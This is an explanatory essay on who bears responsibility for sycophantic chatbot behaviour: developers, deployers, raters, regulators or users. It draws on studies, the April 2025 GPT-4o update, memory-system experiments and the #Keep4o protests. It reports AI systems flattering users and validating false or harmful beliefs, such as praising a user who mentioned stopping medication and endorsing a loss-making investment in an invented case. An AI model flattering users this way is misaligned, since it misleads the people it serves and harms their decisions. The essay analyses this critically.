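# Who is responsible for sycophantic AI behaviour: developers, policymakers or users

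## What is sycophantic AI behaviour, and what does it mean to be responsible for it?

Sycophancy in AI is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies train on very large amounts of text to write replies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word assumes a flatterer who hopes to gain something. A language model needn't have anything to gain, so the word describes a chatbot's answers rather than its motives. Any motives, and any responsibility, have to be looked for among the people who develop, regulate and use the chatbot.

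In an invented case, Dana, a warehouse supervisor, uses a money-coaching app that her employer pays for. She tells the app's chatbot that she is about to put her $40,000 savings into a friend's café, and she pastes in last year's accounts, which she thinks show a healthy profit. They show a loss in nine of the twelve months and over the year as a whole. She adds that her brother wants her to wait, but that he has always been jealous of her. The chatbot replies that the numbers look strong, that her brother's doubts are probably more about him than about her, and that founders back their own instincts. Dana signs the following week, and by spring the café has closed and she has lost her savings.

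Several people could have prevented this. The developer, the company that trained the model and decided when to release it, could have trained it to check figures before praising them, or delayed the release until it did. The deployer, the company that built the coaching app on the model, could have written a better system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. The app's prompt told the model to be upbeat and keep customers motivated. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The people who rate sample answers for the developer could have marked down the flattering ones. A legislator or regulator could have required a test for this kind of failure before anyone sold the app as a money coach. Dana's employer could have chosen another app or warned its staff about this one. A school would be in the same position if Dana were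 a student. Dana could have shown the accounts to someone who knows how to read them.

### When agreement becomes sycophancy

Dana's exchange contains two kinds of sycophancy. Her claim about the café's profit is checkable and wrong, so agreeing with it is factual sycophancy. The standard example in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a user who writes that Nice is the capital of France. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the model to change a factual answer in response to the user's opinion.

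The remark about the brother is different because nobody can look up whether he is jealous, and the chatbot has only Dana's side. Social sycophancy means endorsing the user's actions, self-image or side of a dispute, where there is often no single correct answer. Cheng and colleagues, whose study *Science* published in 2026, introduced the term because defining sycophancy as agreement with explicit statements leaves out much of it. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong". The reply "No, your actions make sense" contradicts the user's words but is still what the user hoped to hear.

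So agreement alone is a poor sign of the problem, and a chatbot that never agreed with anyone would be useless. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, a position paper from Duke University, offer a test with three conditions, and an answer counts as sycophantic only if it meets all of them:

1. The user gives a cue: a belief, preference, assumption or self-image, whether stated or implied.
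2. The answer shifts towards the cue, by endorsing it, praising it or carrying on as if it were true.
3. The shift costs the answer some of its quality. The facts get looser, a premise escapes scrutiny, certainty grows without grounds, the model drops its own position for no good reason, or a needed correction or relevant alternative goes missing.

Politeness passes this test easily, since a friendly tone does not shift the answer. Empathy may shift it without doing harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels embarrassed after a presentation and asks for both reassurance and honesty. The reply acknowledges that the embarrassment makes sense, adds that one awkward presentation doesn't define anyone's ability, and suggests picking one or two moments to improve. Justified agreement is also fine, because when a user produces new evidence and the model revises its answer, the answer improves.

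A researcher tells an AI assistant that their advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to their paper is surely ready for a top conference. One possible reply names some strengths and suggests checking whether the introduction motivates the problem well enough for reviewers. Another agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and recommends against spending much time on revision. Neither reply contains a statement that could be looked up and found false, but only the second is sycophantic, because it treats an open question as settled.

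In Dana's case, the cue is easy to identify. To establish a shift, someone would have to give the chatbot the same accounts without her comment. If it still calls them strong, the model is bad at reading accounts, which is a different fault. Li and colleagues wrote neutral and reversed versions of their prompts for such comparisons. The loss of quality is easy to show for the accounts, but for the brother it takes an argument, namely that the reply treated Dana's theory as settled and left out the possibility that he had read the figures.

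In a small pilot, annotators surprisingly disagreed more about whether the user had given a cue than about whether quality had suffered. Three annotators applied the test to 48 exchanges, and Li and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.46 on the cue, 0.72 on quality and 0.67 on the final verdict. The evidence is thin because two of the three annotators co-wrote the paper, and the exchanges were invented, with clear and borderline cases planned in advance.

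Not everyone will accept the test. Some would rather stick to factual accuracy, which is easier to check and reproduce, while others would count all excessive praise, even if no one can show that it did harm. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the behaviour. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that look at false claims, personal conflicts, political opinions and the framing of requests for advice. Still, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta use much the same test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They study what they call inappropriate agreement, and their automated grader checks whether the user's claim deserves support before checking whether the model supported it. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples. This suggests that people can apply a similar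 definition fairly consistently, though it doesn't prove the definition right.

### How training rewards agreement

Such answers come partly from preference training, which adjusts a model to produce answers people rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a separate model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the final step, this second model gave each new answer a score, called the reward signal, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now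 mix several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, mentions correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, which is judged partly from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

None of these steps is designed to produce flattery, but training encourages it when agreeing with a mistaken user earns a higher score than correcting one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, under light training pressure, a model agrees with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on how much the model's answers varied beforehand, and it is close to zero if the model would almost always have given the same answer whatever the user thought.

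How much human raters are to blame for sycophancy is less clear than people often assume. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human ratings. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. They also found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A coaching app that keeps notes on its customers does something similar, and the deployer chooses whether to keep those notes.

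### Three senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for what happened to Dana?" can mean who caused the chatbot's answer, who is to blame or legally liable for her loss, or who has a duty to stop the same thing happening to the next customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes causing a harm from being blameworthy for it. The duty to prevent the next harm is separate from both because it concerns the future.

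Philosophers usually count a person as a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without that person's act or omission. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) warns that someone who meets this test is not necessarily the most important cause, let alone to blame. Nearly everyone in the story may meet it, since the developer's training and the deployer's system prompt shaped the reply, the raters' choices went into the score, and Dana supplied the cue.

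Blame requires more than contributing to an outcome. On the standard view that Thompson sets out, people are to blame only if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A rater who preferred the warmer of two answers because the instructions asked for a supportive tone contributed to the outcome, but is very hard to blame for it, since Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors could not see the contexts in which a given answer would be used. A company that deploys a model with instructions to be upbeat about money, and never tests it on a bad plan, has a weaker excuse. Ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known that such mistakes were likely, and OpenAI had publicly explained in May 2025 how a chatbot can come to validate doubts and urge impulsive actions.

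Legal liability tends to follow blame, but not always. Some forms of product liability, the law that makes manufacturers or sellers pay for harm from defective products, require no proof of carelessness. Under a rule of comparative fault, a court would reduce Dana's compensation in proportion to her share of the blame.

The duty to prevent the next case can fall on a different party. If the deployer has since gone bankrupt, it is as blameworthy as before but can no longer protect anyone. Dana's employer did little to bring about her loss and may owe her nothing, but if the rest of the staff still have the app, a warning from the employer would now do more good than one from almost anybody else. Similarly, a regulator with the power to demand tests of money-coaching apps wrote no part of the reply, but it has a duty because of what it can do next.

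People who argue about sycophancy often switch between these senses. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found that some Reddit users attributed the behaviour to a by-product of training, others to a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, and others held users themselves responsible. These views can all be true at once, if the by-product is a cause, the business decision is a fault, and users have some duty to take care. The same distinctions apply to companies' own statements. OpenAI wrote of user feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It wrote this after admitting that launching the update was the wrong call and before promising better testing, so it accepted some blame and a duty for the future, but it did not concede that it owes anybody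 compensation.

### The problem of many hands

Distinguishing these senses of responsibility still leaves a difficulty that Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. In government, so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible for it, and each can deny being the one responsible. Thompson rejected two common solutions, assigning responsibility by rank and spreading it over the whole group, and proposed examining each person's own contribution and excuses.

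Responsibility is hard to assign in Dana's case because everyone involved has an excuse that is partly true. The developer can blame the deployer's system prompt, and the deployer can say it bought the model ready-made and can't retrain it. The raters can say they followed their instructions. The regulator can say it had no mandate from the legislature, and the employer can say it only passed on a benefit. Dana can say she relied on a product sold to her as a coach.

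A company isn't excused for selling an agreeable chatbot because a rival would otherwise have sold one, though in a competitive market it may be tempted to argue this. Thompson observes that the same excuse would clear every other party too, leaving nobody responsible. He proposes counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Many people contributed to the outcome "Dana lost her savings", but a much smaller group, most of them at the deployer, contributed to "nobody tried the coaching app on a bad investment before launch".

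Responsibility is also divided within a single company. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the problem of many hands to machine learning, where no one person is responsible for all the development decisions, different groups of engineers contribute different parts, and the product often depends on software from other firms. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former officials of American consumer protection agencies list questions for AI companies, including who authorised the release of a model update, which executive is directly accountable for sycophancy, and how much that executive's pay depends on user growth. That they had to ask shows that outsiders can see little of how companies assign this responsibility.

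Thompson thinks blaming only individuals is inadequate because the harm may exceed anything that any of them did, while blaming only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent. He would also make a named person or body responsible for watching for faults in how an organisation works, with the authority to correct them or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to blame if a fault recurs. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and he admits that the two conflict, since the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it. Dana's case is more complicated because the contributors are separate companies, a public authority and a private person, and nobody has authority over all of them to assign these responsibilities. A legislator comes closest, but is also one of the contributors.

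## Which decisions produce the behaviour, and who makes them?

Several earlier decisions made it likely that Dana's chatbot would call her accounts strong. Raters compared sample answers, a developer turned their judgements into a score and released a model that scored well, and a deployer added a prompt and perhaps a memory. Dana then worded her message. These decisions differ greatly in how much they could have changed the answer, and in who was free to make them differently.

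### The raters

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters like agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran the best-known test of this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers in which the company's crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features, and it was right on 71.3% of the pairs held back for checking.

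Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But any single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by only up to about 6%, and raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

A second experiment suggests that raters sometimes prefer sycophantic answers out of ignorance rather than a liking for flattery. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that corrected the mistake and explained why, and one that agreed with it as persuasively as possible. The crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconceptions, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, perhaps because raters who can't tell that an answer is wrong pick the more convincing one.

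Later work has confirmed the preference for agreement, but it now looks weaker and more variable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slight lean towards agreement across three collections of ratings, including the same Anthropic collection, but it depended heavily on where the ratings came from. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. In Anthropic's collection the margin was 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries to study differences in values, raters preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

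Raters therefore control little beyond their own verdicts. The developer chooses the raters and decides what to ask them, whether they may check facts, and how many of the sample questions contain a mistake worth correcting. Raters also can't account for all of the sycophancy, since Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before the training stage that used the score. If the score had strongly penalised sycophancy, that stage should have removed it, but they did not see this happen.

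### The score

Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer grades each answer for quality and for user approval, and that the reward is a weighted average of the two. A candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. A flattering answer gets 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval carries a share *w* of the weight, the rewards are:

- candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
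- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6 + 0.3*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.3*w*, which happens when *w* is more than one third. With a fifth of the weight on approval, the candid answer is ahead by 0.74 to 0.66. With half the weight on approval, it is behind by 0.65 to 0.75, and training will push the model towards flattery. The ratings from users and from the people judging quality are the same in both cases. The result differs only because somebody working for the developer changed *w*.

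Real rewards combine more signals than this, and the effect of each may be hard to isolate. Still, OpenAI likewise writes that, in its own training, the choice of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the resulting behaviour. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI doesn't give the weights or say who set them.

Shapira and colleagues looked at how often reward models, the programs that produce these scores, favour the wrong answer. They took factual questions in which the user pushes towards something false, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Sycophancy rose with the number of replies on the questions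 where the score favoured agreement, but the same procedure reduced it on the rest. So optimising harder for a score isn't bad in itself, and may help, provided the score favours correct answers.

A developer can also produce a bad score without human raters, by having a second language model judge answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write such criteria for 20 attractive-sounding values, with no mention of sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a copy of a small model from Meta's Llama family on each set of criteria, and another copy on criteria that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The gap is modest, and the researchers had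 picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. With values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The result still shows that a developer could stop using human raters and have the same problem.

### The launch: GPT-4o in April 2025

A model that scores badly can harm users only once somebody releases it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

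OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This corresponds to an increase in *w* in the invented example. The company called this an early assessment and did not claim to know how much each change contributed. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

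Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those given the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model by talking to it, said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

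OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy before releasing it, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. It also had researchers working on related problems, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. The update did well in the tests OpenAI ran, but a few experienced people had a bad feeling about it. The company decided to release it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

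The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of what users then reported. When one user wrote about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches.

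Employees later gave the *New York Times* an account that reflects worse on OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of the investigation, describes how the company narrowed many candidate versions of the model down to a handful and tested those on users. Users clearly preferred the answers from one that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management approved it.

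By OpenAI's account, its managers gave too little weight to a vague unease, while by the employees' account they overruled a specific warning, which would be considerably worse. Documents released in the lawsuits over GPT-4o may show which account is right. The answer makes little difference to who caused the launch, because in both accounts people at OpenAI saw that they had a choice and made it.

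The problem began before the April update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Altman and other executives were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder adds that the March version OpenAI went back to also had sycophancy problems. The new reward signal therefore can't be the whole explanation, and rolling back the update did not fix the problems in earlier versions.

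Everything up to this point happened inside OpenAI or under its instructions. Neither the raters nor the public had a vote on the launch. The public did not know to look for a change, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it.

### What deployers add

OpenAI's repair on the Sunday night suggests that deployers can influence sycophancy too, since they also write system prompts. OpenAI edited the system prompt without retraining the model, and expected this to undo much of the damage quickly. A system prompt may also have made the problem worse at launch. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". The company that built Dana's coaching app wrote a system prompt telling the model to be upbeat.

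The best evidence on what deployers contribute concerns memory systems, which extract short notes from a user's past conversations and give them to the model in later ones. A deployer can buy one from a firm that had no part in training the model. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested three such products, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, on five models. They generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken view about science, medicine or everyday morals, then asked the model the underlying question. They counted how often the model gave the user's wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without the history.

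On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's view 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had Mem0's notes instead. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 1.6% and 40.2%. The questions came from a set of dilemmas with broad agreement about the right thing to do. On science and medicine the effect was much smaller, with GPT-5.2 going from 1.1% to 3.7% at worst.

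The notes seem to cause the harm because they keep what the user said and lose the assistant's reply. With Mem0, the model later adopted the user's mistake almost as often when the assistant in the earlier conversation had been critical (42.1%) as when it had been supportive (43.7%). If the user had then admitted being wrong, the figure dropped to 6.9%. So if the coaching app had once warned Dana about the nine bad months, a system like this might have stored only that her friend's café was profitable.

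These conversations were artificial, but a smaller study with real ones had similar results. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without a profile drawn from each student's conversations. The profile made overly agreeable advice 45% more common for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

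Deployers also build software that lets a model act in several steps, for example by checking and revising its work before handing it over. Developers call this agentic scaffolding. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave six models 200 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fake, and asked which were which. Each model judged every review under four conditions, for 4,800 judgements in all:

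1. It answered once.
2. It answered, and the user asked whether it was sure.
3. It answered, and the user said that it was wrong and that the opposite was true.
4. It answered, listed reasons for and against its answer, and then answered again.

When the user asked only "Are you sure?", the model reversed 4% to 11% of its answers. When the user contradicted it, the model gave up a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials, depending on the model, and average accuracy fell by 6.3 points. Accuracy also fell by about 3.5 points when the model listed reasons and answered again, with no opinion from the user.

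This evidence against deployers needs some care, because some of the paper's figures don't agree. On average the models abandoned a right answer in 19.4% of the contradicted trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. Since there were only two possible answers, accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, roughly double what Jittham reports. The headline result is a 12.8-point rise in how often the models called a review truthful, but the paper's figures for the six models average 11.2. Mistaking a fake review for a genuine one is also gullibility, which is different from siding with the user. The scaffolding was simulated, the models are no longer current, and the user's contradiction had the largest effect. The paper still supports a more limited point, that a deployer may make a model less accurate just by having it reconsider. The memory experiments are much better evidence that a deployer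 can make someone else's model more sycophantic.

It is harder to say how much of the result is due to the deployer, because the same addition affects different models so differently. The user profile that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested raised inappropriate agreement by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Because the profile and the training act together, the flattery can't be divided into a percentage for each, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. It makes more sense to ask whether either company could have prevented the flattery on its own, and often each could have. The developer could have trained a model that is hard to sway, and the deployer could have left the profile out or tested the finished product on a user who was wrong.

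### What users add

Users influence the answer through their wording. Sharma and colleagues found that tentatively suggesting a wrong answer, with the words "but I'm really not sure", reduced the accuracy of 2023 models by up to 27%. In later tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it.

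But the difference between models was far larger. On the same messages, with no profile added, one model agreed inappropriately 0.18% of the time and another 47.88%. A user who states an opinion gives the model an opportunity to flatter, but the developer has a great deal of control over how the model responds. It would also be odd to fault Dana for telling the chatbot what she thought of the accounts, since that is how people ask for advice.

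The more serious charge against users is that their ratings reward flattery. Companies train chatbots to produce what people approve of, and people approve of flattery, so on this view users are getting what they asked for. Some evidence supports this. The users in OpenAI's test preferred the sycophantic version, and some users protested when the company later withdrew GPT-4o altogether. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that ratings are most biased when the person who asked the question rates the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour an answer that confirms it. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is this kind of rating.

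The reply is that a rating has no effect until a developer decides how to use it, and the evidence favours this reply. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's model in the last week of April 2025, partly by putting users' clicks to a new use, with no sudden change in users' taste for flattery. Sharma and colleagues had already found how much the use of ratings matters. They placed a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation scored by the program that rated answers for Claude 2. The program then picked consistently less sycophantic answers, although the ratings behind it stayed the same.

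A developer can use feedback from its users without always following it. It might argue that it can't ignore what users like, because it has rivals and because a thumbs-down, as OpenAI notes, usually means that something went wrong. But it still decides how to use that feedback. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it did so, according to Georgetown Law. Her criticism concerns a decision made by OpenAI, not by its users.

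User feedback over that weekend also helped convince OpenAI to reverse the update. Users' approval had earlier led to the model's release, so the company had to work out which feedback to believe. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but not how much that should count if the answer is wrong. OpenAI decided that for what it put at 500 million people a week.

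## If people prefer agreeable answers, is the behaviour their own choice?

A company that sells a flattering chatbot can tell its critics that customers like the answers and choose to come back. A business doesn't usually have to apologise for giving adults what they enjoy, so if this defence works, much of the responsibility for sycophancy passes from developers to users.

The defence that users choose sycophantic behaviour holds only if they like agreeable answers, have a fair idea of what those answers do to them, and bear any harm themselves.

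### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

The fullest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose *Science* article of March 2026 tests both chatbots and people. They tried 11 models, four of them proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven came from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, which let anyone download them. Each model answered three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, for which the researchers also had human answers
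- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong (in all of these the readers had voted against the writer)
- 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The researchers counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no side. Their main result is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be in percentage points, which would make the gap larger than it sounds. The Decoder reads the chart for the advice questions that way, putting the 11 models 38 to 55 points above the human rate of 39%. On that reading, the average model endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies that took a side, more than twice the human rate.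 Most replies took no side, however, so only 885 of the median model's 3,027 replies were counted.

The models backed the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions. Reddit's voters are not a moral authority, but the researchers report similar results using paid crowdworkers' judgements instead.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes. Reddit voters had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong, but participants weren't told this. They read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either backed or criticised them. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise,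 take the initiative or change their behaviour. The table compares participants who got flattering responses with those who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

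An October 2025 preprint has slightly different figures and includes only two of the experiments. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

*Seeking a sounding board* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a man in the live chats who had quarrelled with his partner over whether he should have talked to his ex-girlfriend. He began by admitting that he might have played down his partner's feelings. A few messages later he had decided that she was in the wrong and that her anger was a red flag.

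People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more. They rated their likelihood of coming back with similar questions 13% higher.

The effects on judgement were smallest in the live chats, which come closest to ordinary use. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of flattery alone, because the other chatbot disapproved of the user. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much came from criticism making them reconsider.

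Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict in a single conversation, and the flattering chatbot made them no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, but these results suggest that some of the difference in the *Science* article comes from the benefits of criticism, which users of a flattering chatbot miss.

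### Stronger opinions

Flattery can also harden political opinions, though not by much in one sitting. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that three groups in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o, while a fourth talked to it about cats and dogs. For the gun control groups, GPT-4o had instructions to validate one group's views, instructions to challenge another's, and no instructions for the third. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

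Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made participants' views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made their views 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

That last result counts against the claim that ordinary chatbots are already radicalising their users. It fits better with the *Financial Times* data editor's argument that chatbots tend to draw people towards mainstream and expert opinion, as reported in Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). Rathje and colleagues saw the effect only after they told the model to flatter, which a deployer could also do with one line of a system prompt.

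In the third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, the researchers tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported the user's side, while others validated the user without giving any facts. The one-sided facts made views more extreme, and the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A company could therefore, in principle, keep the validation and balance the facts. The work was still a preprint without peer review when Hedrih described it in January 2026.

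### What three weeks add

None of these experiments can show what happens after months of use. A person's belief that they are right might fade overnight, or a friend might talk them out of it. People might also tire of praise once they notice that the AI praises everything, and those who said they would use it again might not do so.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people over three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal problems with a chatbot that was flattering, neutral or challenging, and the rest used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot came to feel almost as understood by it as by the people around them, and were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

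However, they did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble, and their mood was no worse than with the other chatbots. The effects were small, and the researchers had deliberately picked topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, which is fair if the effects last, but nobody knows yet whether they do. The experiment also cannot show whether people would have kept coming back to the flattering chatbot, because the researchers paid a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions.

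### Customers who wanted GPT-4o back

Some ChatGPT users have campaigned to keep an agreeable model. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, a few months after withdrawing the April update of GPT-4o as too sycophantic. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company changed its mind within 24 hours.

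Much of the protest was about something other than flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". About 13%, including some of the same posts, described a more practical dependence. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to what most ChatGPT users wanted.

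How OpenAI made the change seems to have angered people as much as the change itself. Lai found that posts about losing the choice of model tended also to discuss users' rights, though she can't say that one caused the other. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers far more posts, roughly 57,000 that the researchers could sort by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many concerned OpenAI's response and whether to trust it. Almost 10% were about user rights and the governance of AI.

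OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back earlier because some subscribers needed time to adjust and preferred its "conversational style and warmth", and that newer models now offered a friendly tone and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users revolted again, partly because they found its successor cold. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, but it promised in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* to keep the model available through the API, which lets other companies build products on it. A deployer could therefore keep offering GPT-4o to people who could no longer get it from OpenAI.

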